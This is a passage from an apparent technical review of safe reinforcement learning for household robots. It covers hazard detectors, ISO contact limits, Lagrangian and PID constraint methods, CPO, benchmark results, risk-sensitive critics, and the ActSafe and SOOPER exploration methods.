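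The method in that work requires less work from people, who only have to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. The robot uses these stops to learn a warning system, which can trigger a cautious backup mode. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, uses past examples to set the warning threshold so that the chance of a missed warning stays below a chosen level. This guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the old ones, which is doubtful once the robot's policy changes. Someone also has to watch the robot, and it has to get into trouble often enough to provide examples.

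Learned detectors can be very inaccurate. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that a competing method's failure predictor had an F1 score of 0.33 when a robot inserted computer memory and 0.25 when it folded a towel. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, with 1 as a perfect score. If those two shares were equal, a score of 0.25 would mean that the predictor missed three quarters of the failures and that three quarters of its alarms were false. The UniIntervene team trained this predictor themselves, and its original developers might have achieved higher scores. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had trained and tested existing failure detectors on only one or a few tasks, while a general-purpose robot needs a detector that works on tasks it has never seen.

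### Vision-language models as hazard detectors

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, might cover more harms because they have already learned from text that stoves burn and knives cut. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of household accidents involving robots. GPT-5.1 missed 29% of the hazards and warned before any visible sign of danger in another 38%. InternVL3.5-8B had the best overall score and missed only 9%, but it warned too early in 54% of the videos. In just 22%, its warning came after the first sign of danger and at least 0.2 seconds before the accident became unavoidable. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

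Every video contains a hazard, so the test can't measure how often a model would raise an alarm when there is no hazard. At home, that rate matters more than anything the test does measure. Suppose a model catches 90% of harmful trips and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of trips are harmful, almost three quarters of its alarms are false.

Detection can also be too slow. Pu and colleagues' system, in which a fast model screens the video and a slower one judges uncertain cases, took 3.1 seconds on average and missed 32% of the hazards. They note that hazards typically unfold within a second. A detection that late can't prevent the accident, but it can still serve as a cost if the robot logs its commands and assigns the cost to those it issued about 155 steps earlier. To avoid the delay, *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model during training to predict an action's future safety cost,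 but the robot then learns from any errors in the prediction.

Models do no better at finding hazards already present in a home. In the similarly named *HomeSafeBench* (2025), they explore a simulated home and report what looks dangerous. The best model had an F1 score of 34.7%, against 98.0% for a human inspector. Extra training raised a small model's score from 18.7% to 45.3%. The models missed real hazards far more often than they reported false ones. Missing hazards is the worse error for a constraint because it makes the robot look safer than it is. *TSHA* (2026), which evaluated 22 models, attributes these weaknesses mainly to poor knowledge of household risks.

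### What the ISO standards cover

The most detailed limits on contact between robots and people are in ISO/TS 15066, which the international standards body ISO published for workplaces. According to A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, its force and pressure limits for 29 areas of the body are based on a study of 100 people at the University of Mainz. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the limit is either the onset of pain or of injury, such as swelling or a minor bruise, depending on the risk. Impact, clamping and pressure have separate limits.

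These rules are now part of ISO 10218-2, according to IBF Solutions. But that standard excludes household consumer products and service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025). Designers could still use the limits as thresholds for a cost at every step. They would then have to measure pressure, which depends on whether the robot touches someone with a flat palm or the corner of a tray. Joint torque doesn't show this, and ISO's test methods for such contacts use dedicated force and pressure sensors (ISO, 2023). Work on the limits continues in a project on biomechanical thresholds that began in June 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/AWI 15066-1*. A separate draft report on machinery in general covers the body only up to the shoulders, which would leave out a toddler's head (ISO, 2025).

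ISO 13482 is the standard meant for robots in homes. A second edition, on service robots for personal and commercial use, is due to replace the 2014 edition, on personal care robots. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval, although the testing company Intertek already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. According to ISO's summary, the new edition considers the conditions for physical contact with people and adds information on functional safety, which concerns whether protective functions such as an emergency stop work when needed.

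Neither that summary nor the published scope of ISO 10218-2 mentions a robot that changes its own policy after sale. Intertek lists "software and AI influences on safety" among the topics of the update, which might cover such robots. The omission would matter most for limits that depend on the policy. Motors too weak to injure anyone stay too weak when the policy changes, but a test showing that the robot keeps its distance from children applies only to the policy that was tested.

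### Who should set the budget?

In *SafeVLA*, the developers chose the budget. There is some case for letting a manufacturer do the same, since it knows how often its detector misses harms and can lower the budget to compensate. But it also has a commercial reason to choose a high budget, because a robot that is allowed to bump into more things can finish more chores.

Zhang and colleagues want future constraints to reflect the severity of each harm and the user's preferences. That makes sense for crockery, because owners know things that no manufacturer does, such as which cup belonged to a grandmother. But an owner who accepts more collisions in return for a faster robot also accepts them on behalf of children and visitors.

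The ISO contact limits are a third approach, in which an outside body decides how hard a robot may touch a person. Regulators could build on this approach. The Serbian standards institute's page for the draft of ISO 13482, ISS's *naSRPS EN ISO 13482:2025*, already lists the European Union's 2023 machinery regulation as related law. But a force limit only restricts how hard each contact may be, and a learning robot also needs a budget that restricts how often contacts happen.

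The most workable arrangement is probably for regulators to cap injuries, owners to decide how much damage to their own property to accept, and manufacturers to show that the robot can count both. The injury cap would have to apply to the true rate over a period such as a year, because a manufacturer could meet a cap on the measured rate per trip by fitting a detector that misses more injuries.

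## How do Lagrangian methods enforce a limit, and why do they break it during learning?

Once somebody has chosen a budget for harm, the learning algorithm has to find a policy that stays within it. The most common approach is Lagrangian training, which Zhang and colleagues used for SafeVLA. It penalizes harm and automatically raises or lowers the penalty according to how much harm the robot causes. The final policy often meets the budget, but the robot usually exceeds it during training because the penalty grows only after the algorithm has measured too much harm.

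### A penalty that adjusts itself

Lagrangian methods combine return and cost in a single expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that can't be negative. The CMDP can be treated as a game in which the designers pick a policy to maximize L, and an opponent then picks λ to minimize it. The opponent can drive L towards minus infinity by raising λ if the policy exceeds the budget. If the policy is within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. So the designers should pick the feasible policy with the highest return, which is the solution to the CMDP.

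In practice, an algorithm makes small moves for each side in turn. The robot runs its current policy, and the algorithm estimates J_c from the recorded costs. It then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase J_r − λJ_c, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalised reward r − λc, and repeats the cycle.

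The dish-clearing robot from earlier can carry dishes fast (12 dishes and 0.05 hard collisions per session) or carefully (10 dishes and 0.01 collisions). Fast carrying scores higher as long as the penalty per collision, λ, is below 50. With a budget of 0.02 collisions per session, λ rises while the robot carries fast and falls while it carries carefully, so it ends up near 50 even though nobody knew the collision rates in advance.

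### Five updates

Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. Over five updates, the algorithm measures average costs of 60, 50, 30, 15 and 22 per episode.

| Update | Measured cost | Cost minus budget | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 50 | +25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 15 | −10 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 22 | −3 | 0.52 |

λ was zero when the robot ran the first policy, so cost did not influence its behaviour. The penalty appeared only after the robot had incurred a cost of 60 per episode.

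The differences in the third column add up to 52, and the final multiplier is 0.01 × 52 = 0.52. Unless λ hits zero, it equals its starting value plus η times this running total. Safe periods offset unsafe ones in the total. Counting only the excess, as Xiong and colleagues do, gives 65.

So the robot has to cause harm to reach the right multiplier. If a task needs a multiplier of 0.52, a robot that starts from zero with η = 0.01 must exceed its budget by at least 52 in total to reach it. With η = 1 and an update after every session, the dish robot would need about 1,700 sessions of fast carrying to raise λ to 50, and would have around 83 hard collisions in that time.

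A larger η reduces this harm but makes the multiplier more sensitive to chance. With η = 100, a single collision raises λ by 98, and the dish robot starts carrying carefully. Each session without a collision then lowers λ by 2. After 25 such sessions, λ is below 50 and the robot speeds up again, although carrying fast is as dangerous as before.

### Why the cost overshoots

The multiplier is also slow to come down. In the table, it peaks at update 3, when the cost has fallen almost to the budget, and the high penalty then helps push the cost well below the budget. After that, λ falls until the cost exceeds 25 again. The cost can cross the budget many times before it settles.

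In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this pattern from control engineering. The standard multiplier update is an *integral controller*, which responds to accumulated error and tends to oscillate when badly tuned. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. They also point out that convergence proofs for Lagrangian training have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. The robot may therefore use many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

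Designers could start with a high multiplier instead. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried a starting value of 1,000 on simple simulated tasks. The robot stayed within its limit, but its return could be much lower. A high start may also only postpone the problem, because λ falls while the robot is safe and may be low by the time the robot learns something new. In another of their experiments, where the multiplier started at zero, a simulated four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350. The quantity being limited then rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up. The same could happen when a home robot discovers how to carry a stack of plates in one trip.

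### What zero duality gap promises

Lagrangian training reverses the order of the game by finding the best policy at each λ, and then the λ at which that best score is lowest. In many optimisation problems, this score is higher than any feasible solution can achieve, and the difference between it and the best feasible score is the *duality gap*. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues showed that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if some policy stays strictly under the budget.

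For the dish robot, fast carrying has the highest L when λ is below 50, at 12 − 0.03λ, and careful carrying has the highest L from 50 to 1,000, at 10 + 0.01λ. The highest L is smallest at λ = 50, where it equals 10.5. The best feasible policy carries fast in one session out of four and averages 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 10 = 10.5 dishes, the same value, so there is no gap.

But even the correct multiplier doesn't identify a safe policy. At λ = 50, always carrying fast and always carrying carefully both score 10.5, so training can alternate between them and meet the budget only on average. The result also depends on being able to mix behaviours. If the robot's network could learn only one way of carrying, its best feasible return would be 10 dishes, leaving a gap of half a dish. A neural network can represent only some of the policies that the theorem covers, and training may not find the best of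 those.

Zero duality gap also concerns only the solution, so it places no limit on the harm the robot causes while looking for it.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to make the multiplier respond to the present cost and its trend, as well as to the accumulated excess. After each measurement, their algorithm calculates:

- the present excess, Δ = J_c − d;
- the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ);
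- the latest increase in cost, ∂ = max(0, J_c − previous J_c).

It then sets

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The three terms are *proportional*, *integral* and *derivative*, which give PID its name. Designers choose the weights K_P, K_I and K_D. If K_P and K_D are zero, the PID update is the ordinary Lagrangian update with η = K_I.

With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0, the five costs in the table would produce multipliers of 1.05, 1.10, 0.75, 0.35 and 0.46. The first is three times as high as before, and the multiplier drops sharply as soon as the cost falls below the budget. In real training, the stronger early penalty would also change the later costs.

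The derivative term can act before the robot breaks the limit. Suppose the accumulated excess is zero and the cost rises from 10 to 20, still under the budget of 25. The ordinary multiplier stays at zero, but with K_D = 0.05, the PID multiplier becomes 0.02 × (−5) + 0.05 × 10 = 0.4, which discourages a further rise. This works only if the cost rises gradually enough for the algorithm to measure the increase.

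In simulation, the proportional term removed most of the swings. Raising the learning rate of the ordinary update far enough removed them too, but noise then made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. The proportional term largely avoided this trade-off. Stooke and colleagues measured harm by adding up the amounts by which the robot exceeded the limit, without letting periods below the limit offset them. The proportional term reduced this total in all four environments where they made this comparison, over a wide range of learning rates.

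The right λ, like the right fixed penalty, depends on the size of the rewards. Larger rewards require a higher λ, which an ordinary update takes longer to reach. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Learning was then nearly identical when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

*Saute RL* found PID less helpful, with no significant difference from an ordinary Lagrangian method even after considerable tuning. When a simulated car learned to reach a goal, PID lowered the average cost per training episode from 16.7 to 13.7, but the cost exceeded in only 1% of episodes rose from 64 to 83. The multiplier responds to average cost, so it doesn't directly control the worst episodes.

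### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts the cost of the next policy before the robot uses it. It uses runs of the current policy to estimate how small changes to the network would affect return and cost. It then chooses the change with the highest predicted return among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy inside a *trust region*, where it chooses actions much as the old policy did, on average.

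CPO calculates a new multiplier for each update, so no excess accumulates from one to the next. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, the algorithm takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how badly an update can turn out:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. Mestres and colleagues tested CPO with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the last term about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound allows a cost 140 above the budget. When no step costs more than 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound gives no protection in this case.

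The practical algorithm also treats cost as a linear function of the network's weights, estimates the slope from a limited number of runs, and assumes that the new policy will encounter much the same situations as the old one. Because of these approximations, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by including in the cost the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

In their simulations, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while ordinary Lagrangian training often overcorrected or undercorrected. On most tasks, though, the cost they plotted included the safety margin. A separate comparison showed that the margin helped CPO meet the true limit.

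Later comparisons were less favourable to CPO. Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, simulates robots that move around an open floor, reach goals and avoid hazards. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO there or better. Joshua Achiam co-wrote the CPO, Safety Gym and PID papers, so the criticism did not come from a rival group. CPO still relies on predicting the new policy's cost rather than testing that policy.

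### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO, a method from 2021, does not use a multiplier. If the estimated cost is within the budget, the algorithm takes a step that improves reward, and otherwise it takes a step that reduces cost (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026, *CRAX*).

Given the five costs in the table, CRPO would take three cost-reducing steps and then two reward steps. It doesn't have to build up a penalty, so it reacts at full strength the first time the cost exceeds the budget and stops as soon as the cost is back under. But it also starts reducing cost only after measuring a violation. At a cost of 24.9, it would still take a reward step, even if that step pushed the robot far over the limit.

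In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) propose a more gradual correction. Their algorithm first calculates an improved policy that is guaranteed to be closer to meeting the constraints, then trains a neural network to copy it. They report more stable learning, especially early on, when the policy has no information about where the limits are. Because the correction is gradual, a robot that starts with an unsafe policy still spends some time outside its limits.

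### Results on CRAX

CRAX is a newer benchmark in the style of Safety Gym, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Some tasks involve moving to a goal among hazards. Others limit how a simulated robot walks, for example by requiring a humanoid to crouch under a low ceiling. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times, for 500 million steps each time. They called the final policy safe if its average cost was below 25 per episode.

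In the table below, a win means the highest reward among the safe methods on one of the 24 combinations of task and level. Every method except PPO, which ignores cost, uses a constraint or penalty.

| Method | Safe, all levels | Safe, hardest level | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 96% | 100% | 2 |
| PID Lagrangian | 79% | 88% | 1 |
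| Sauté | 25% | 12% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | 58% | 38% | 3 |

The ordinary Lagrangian method was safe most often, though it generally earned less reward than the leaders. P3O, which increases a penalty when the robot violates the constraint, had the most wins. FOCOPS, which limits the size of policy updates much as CPO does, came second. The comparison did not include CPO.

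Tomilin and colleagues also measured excess cost during training for four of the methods on the easiest level, without letting costs below the budget offset costs above it. P3O had the highest excess on all but one task. When a humanoid learned to walk below a speed limit, P3O's average excess over training was larger than the budget, although its final policy was safe. The PID method had less excess than the ordinary Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the budget, which supports Stooke and colleagues' claim. Its final policy was also safe on all eight tasks, while the ordinary Lagrangian's was safe on seven. The ordinary Lagrangian's final policy was safe more often than the PID method's only at the two harder levels, for which Tomilin and colleagues don't report excess during training.

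On two tasks, all four methods clearly exceeded the budget during training. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to a lack of prior knowledge, which a multiplier can't supply.

Starting from a capable policy doesn't necessarily help. The CRAX researchers trained some policies for reward alone at the hardest level, then continued with constrained learning. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target among hazards, every method except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit at the end of training. This result matters for fine-tuning pre-trained robots with Lagrangian methods, although CRAX's small networks are very different from a household robot's.

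The rankings also depend on ordinary settings. On a block-pushing task, lowering one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Results also vary between training runs. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval typically extended about 40% of the average score to either side, and with five it still extended 22%. A household's robot would go through only one such run, so it could do much worse than the average.

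Most of these results also rely on sensor readings that give the simulated robot the direction and distance of hazards. With camera images, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the methods earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the budget. Home robots depend heavily on cameras, so constrained learning would probably be harder in a kitchen than the main table suggests.

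### How much practice a guarantee requires

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) calculates how many episodes a learner needs to find a good policy within a budget. The result covers worlds with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. The learner gathers its own data by acting.

In the *relaxed* setting, the final policy may exceed the budget by ε and fall short of the best return by ε. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this takes

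SAH³ / ε²

episodes. In the *strict* setting, the final policy may not exceed the budget at all, and the number becomes

SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

where ζ, the *Slater constant*, is the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. When ζ is small, even the safest policy is close to the limit, so the learner needs more precise estimates to tell safe policies from unsafe ones.

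The relaxed result matches the known minimum for unconstrained learning, so in theory a budget adds little to the practice needed if the final policy may exceed it slightly. The strict setting multiplies the number of episodes by (H/ζ)².

For a tiny household problem with 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives four million episodes, which would take 219 years at 50 episodes a day. With ζ = 2, the strict formula gives 100 times as many. The formulas omit some factors, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they do show why robots need simulation, prior data or networks that generalise from one situation to another.

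Both guarantees apply only to the policy the algorithm finally returns. To encourage exploration, the algorithm underestimates the harm of actions it has seldom tried, so a robot that had never picked up a wine glass by the stem would treat this grip as less harmful than its data suggested. This helps the robot learn efficiently but makes it less cautious. Liu and colleagues also bound the total violation during learning, but in their measure safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones.

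The algorithm avoids one weakness of ordinary Lagrangian training. It performs the alternating updates inside a learned model of the world, so the multiplier can swing back and forth without a separate trial on the robot for each swing. The learner then acts on a mixture of the resulting policies.

### Robust safe gradient flow

Mestres and colleagues aim to keep every policy near or within the limit, not only the last one. Their method, robust safe gradient flow, restricts each update more tightly as the policy approaches the limit.

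Let V = J_c − d, so that V is negative when the policy is safe. The algorithm changes the network's weights by hξ, where h is the step size and ξ the direction. It chooses the ξ closest to the direction that improves reward, subject to

αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

The middle term is the predicted rate at which cost will change. The last term is a margin for error that grows with the length of ξ. The constant α controls how fast the policy may use up the remaining budget.

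If the measurements are exact and the steps small enough, a safe policy's distance to the limit can shrink by at most a fraction αh per update. Suppose αh is 0.1 and the budget is 25. A policy with a cost of 15 may rise to 16 after one update and 16.9 after the next, but it never crosses 25. A policy that starts at 60 must fall to at most 56.5 and then to at most about 53.4. The method can keep a safe policy safe, but an unsafe one may need many updates to recover, so a home robot would need to start with a safe policy.

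Real measurements contain errors, so the theorem guarantees only that the cost stays within a margin above the limit, with the high but gradually declining probability described earlier. The margin includes any systematic bias in the estimates, which more practice runs can't remove. The theorem also assumes that the slope of the cost changes smoothly with the network's weights and that an acceptable direction exists at every update.

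The number of runs the theorem requires grows with the number of weights, and the network for the humanoid's squatting task had more than 160,000. Even if we allow a 0.1% chance of error per update and an error tolerance as large as the largest possible value of one component of the estimated slope, the theorem requires over six million runs for each update. Mestres and colleagues used 4,096 simulated robots for about half a second each.

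They acknowledge that their experiments didn't meet the theorem's requirements for practice runs or step size, and that they have no tight estimate of the bias. In the practical version, PPO proposes an update, which is used if it satisfies the condition above and is otherwise replaced with the closest direction that does. Over five training runs on the squatting task, this method was safer than the ordinary Lagrangian method at a similar level of performance, and it beat CPO on both safety and performance. These results are encouraging evidence for the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't explain them because its conditions didn't hold.

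All the learning took place in simulation. The squatting policy trained for about 590 million steps, equivalent to 137 days of continuous practice at 50 commands a second. Mestres and colleagues then transferred finished policies to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. But neither robot updated its policy on the hardware, so the trials didn't test whether the method keeps a physical robot within its limits while it learns.

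## How do risk and uncertainty guide safe exploration?

Lagrangian training usually responds to the average cost a robot has already incurred. This average does not show how bad the worst trips are, and it gives little information about actions the robot has never tried. These problems need different remedies because the first comes from randomness in outcomes and the second from the robot's lack of experience.

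Suppose the fetching robot carries a mug down a hallway past a child's bedroom, and the child might run out. After thousands of trips the robot can estimate how often this happens, but it still can't tell whether it will happen on the next trip. Researchers call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, which remains however much data the robot has. Someone has also just waxed the floor, and the robot doesn't know how far it will slide when it brakes. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, or ignorance, and a few slow test stops would remove most of it. The robot should always slow down near the bedroom door, but it only needs to drive slowly on the new wax until it has learned how far it slides.

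### Limiting the worst trips

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures risk from chance as the average cost over a stated worst fraction α of outcomes. If 95 of every 100 trips have a cost of 0 and the other five have a cost of 10, the mean is 0.5, so the robot meets an expected-cost budget of 1. But the worst 5% of trips average 10, ten times the budget. To meet a CVaR limit of 1 for α = 5%, the robot would have to cut the costly trips from five in 100 to one in 200.

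The CVaR depends strongly on α. With α = 0.1, it is the average over the worst 10% of trips, here five harmful and five harmless ones, which is 5. With α = 1, it is the mean over all trips, 0.5.

An ordinary safety critic can't enforce such a limit, because it predicts only the expected future cost. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained critics that estimate the whole distribution of future costs. Their method raises a Lagrange multiplier when the estimated CVaR, rather than the mean, exceeds the budget.

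Their simpler critic learns a mean and a variance and treats the distribution as Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. The CVaR is then

mean + k × standard deviation, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For the worst 5%, k is about 2.06. In the example above, the standard deviation is about 2.18, so the formula gives 0.5 + 2.06 × 2.18, or about 5. That is half the true value, even though the mean and variance are exactly right. A bell curve can't represent a robot that nearly always delivers the mug cleanly and occasionally drops it.

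The other critic uses *quantile regression*. The network receives a fraction, such as 0.95, and learns to output the cost that 95% of outcomes stay below. During training, an output that is too low at this fraction incurs 19 times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. To estimate the CVaR for α = 0.05, the algorithm averages the network's outputs for random fractions between 0.95 and 1.

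Yang and colleagues compared the two critics on a toy game in which a spy earns reward by collecting information and incurs cost by leaving traces. In one version, the spy always completes 100 missions, and the total cost roughly follows a bell curve. In the other, spies who have learned too little after five missions retire early, so the totals form two clusters. With a limit on the worst 10% of episodes (α = 0.1), both critics produced policies that met the limit in the first version, but only the quantile critic did so in the second. In that version, the Gaussian critic was safe only when the limit covered at least the worst 70% of episodes (α ≥ 0.7), which is close to limiting the mean.

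### Why the tail is hard to learn

Better statistics can't make up for accidents missing from the data. If 5% of trips include an accident, there is a 36% chance that 20 trips include none, and the estimated CVaR is then zero. Rarer accidents are even easier to miss. A robot that makes 50 trips a day and pins someone's arm on one trip in 1,000 has a 61% chance of getting through its first ten days without pinning anyone's arm. If it does, a distributional critic trained on those ten days would have no example of the accident that matters most.

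The estimates also become less reliable as α shrinks. In the spy game, even the quantile critic's policies were further from the limit at small α, though on the safe side of it. Stricter limits also reduced the reward. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extended risk-averse limits to robots that must meet several constraints at once, such as avoiding collisions and keeping their balance.

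Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes the safety limit more sensitive to severe accidents, but a critic can't learn CVaR from experience unless some of those accidents happen.

### Measuring ignorance

A robot can be cautious about an accident it has never had if it can recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Many methods do this with a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. An *ensemble* is a group of these models, usually neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where the robot has plenty of data and differ where it has little, so their spread, σ, serves as a measure of the robot's ignorance. For a wine glass held by the rim, five networks might all predict a tilt of about two degrees, while for the untried stem grip their predictions might range from one degree to 14.

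Theoretical work more often uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that calculates both a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ from the data. These define a *confidence set*, which contains every dynamics function f that satisfies

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

in every state s and for every action a, with β setting the width. The model is *well calibrated* if the true dynamics lie in this set with high probability. Gaussian processes give this guarantee under stated assumptions, but they are hard to scale to camera images and large amounts of data. Ensembles scale well but offer no such guarantee, since five networks can agree and all be wrong.

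The algorithm can then use the set optimistically for reward and pessimistically for cost. Suppose the models predict that the stem grip clears between 9 and 14 dishes per session and causes between 0.010 and 0.030 breakages, against a budget of 0.020. An optimistic planner assumes 14 dishes, which makes the grip worth trying. If that estimate is too high, the robot finds out and only clears a few fewer dishes. A pessimistic planner assumes 0.030 breakages and rules out the grip, because an underestimate would mean more broken dishes for the household. If later data narrow the breakage range to between 0.010 and 0.018, the grip becomes available. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, described earlier, was optimistic about cost too, so it could not guarantee safety during learning.

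### ActSafe

A robot that is pessimistic about safety still needs a way to collect the data that would make a forbidden policy permissible. In *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024), the robot starts with a set of policies already known to be safe, for example from a simulator or demonstrations. It spends its first episodes on the safe policies it knows least about, regardless of reward.

The idealised algorithm adds a new policy to the set if it is close enough to one already there. Suppose the budget is 1, a known policy has a worst-case cost of 0.7, and switching to the new policy could add at most 0.4. The total of 1.1 exceeds the budget. If more data reduce the known policy's worst-case cost to 0.55, the total falls to 0.95 and the algorithm adds the new policy. A robot that only pursues reward may never collect those data, because the episodes that would supply them may yield little reward.

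After this expansion phase, the algorithm optimizes for reward within the enlarged set. According to a proof by As and colleagues, with high probability every policy used along the way meets the expected-cost budget, and the final policy is close to the best the robot could safely reach. The number of episodes in the guarantee grows with the sixth power of episode length if everything else stays the same, so doubling the episode length multiplies that number by 64.

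Using Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten exploratory episodes on each of two simple simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that planned with only the mean prediction was unsafe, which is good evidence that ActSafe's pessimism kept it safe. However, its final reward was lower than that of the unsafe alternatives.

For simulated robots that learned from camera images, As and colleagues switched to ensembles and allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. They intended the warm-up to represent data collection under supervision. It made up less than 5% of the total data, but at 50 commands a second it would last over an hour. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than competing methods, but earned slightly less reward than one of them.

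### SOOPER's handover rule

SOOPER (Wendl et al., ICLR 2026) starts from a single safe prior policy instead of a set. This prior is cautious and can already do the task, though not very well. The robot tries out a learning policy and hands control to the prior before the budget runs out.

To decide when, the algorithm predicts what would happen if the robot took its proposed action a in state s and the prior chose every action after that:

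Q(s, a) = E[(c₀ + λσ₀) + γ(c₁ + λσ₁) + γ²(c₂ + λσ₂) + …]

Here cₖ is the predicted cost k steps ahead, σₖ is the model's uncertainty at that step, and λ sets the penalty for uncertainty. With a large enough λ, Q is at least as high as the cost under the worst model in the confidence set. The algorithm therefore avoids an intractable search for that model.

At step t of an episode, the robot may take the action only if

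(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

and otherwise the prior chooses the action. Suppose the budget d is 1 and γ is 0.9. At step 1, the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.6, and Q is 0.5. The total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05, so the prior takes over. If 0.2 of that prediction was a penalty for uncertainty and more data later halve it, the total becomes 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.96. The robot can then try the same action.

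Each action that passes the check leaves enough budget, on average, for the prior policy to finish the episode. The robot can therefore visit places the prior would avoid, such as a narrow gap between two chairs, as long as the prior could get it out at an acceptable expected cost.

As with other discounted limits, harm late in a long episode hardly counts. A γ closer to 1 would give that harm more weight, but the λ in the proof contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which rises from 99 to 999 when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999. Designers would then have to accept much more caution to keep the guarantee.

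### Planning with terminations

The learning policy trains on trajectories generated by the dynamics model, so it can try dangerous actions without breaking anything. Each trajectory stops as soon as the handover rule would trigger. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would have earned from that point.

Suppose the dish-clearing robot has put six dishes in the rack and could save time by reaching across the glasses. That would trigger a handover to the prior, which would clear at least three more dishes, so the reach scores nine. If reaching around the glasses avoids the handover and lets the policy clear five more, it scores 11, and training favours it. If no action does better than the prior, the policy loses nothing by handing over.

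These terminations build the limit into the task, so Wendl and colleagues can use ordinary reinforcement learning without a Lagrange multiplier. They add a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so the robot explores while it works, whereas ActSafe explores in a separate phase. When they removed the terminations, costs stayed high in two simulated tasks because nothing in training discouraged the policy from triggering handovers. With terminations, the robot needed the prior less and less.

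### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the combination of the learning policy and the prior stays within the expected-cost budget in every episode. Several of the proof's conditions would be hard to meet in a kitchen.

The proof assumes that unpredictable disturbances are Gaussian noise with the same variance at every step, which poorly describes a disturbance such as a toddler running in. It also requires the robot's dynamics and costs to change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. A plate at the edge of a table violates this assumption, because moving it a millimetre can make it fall. The complexity of the dynamics must also have a known bound, so that the model can generalise from limited data. Wendl and colleagues use this condition to show that the confidence set shrinks as data accumulate, but the safety guarantee also requires the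 true dynamics to lie inside that set.

The most demanding assumption is that, from every state, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best feasible policy. A prior that is safe from the usual starting positions may not meet this condition. Suppose the prior has only carried one plate at a time, and the learning policy selects an action that would pick up a stack of four. If the model correctly predicts that the prior would drop the stack, the handover rule forbids picking it up, and the robot never learns to carry stacks, even if the best policy could do so safely. If the model wrongly predicts that the prior could carry the stack, the robot may pick it up and then, as it tilts, switch to the prior, which can't hold it.

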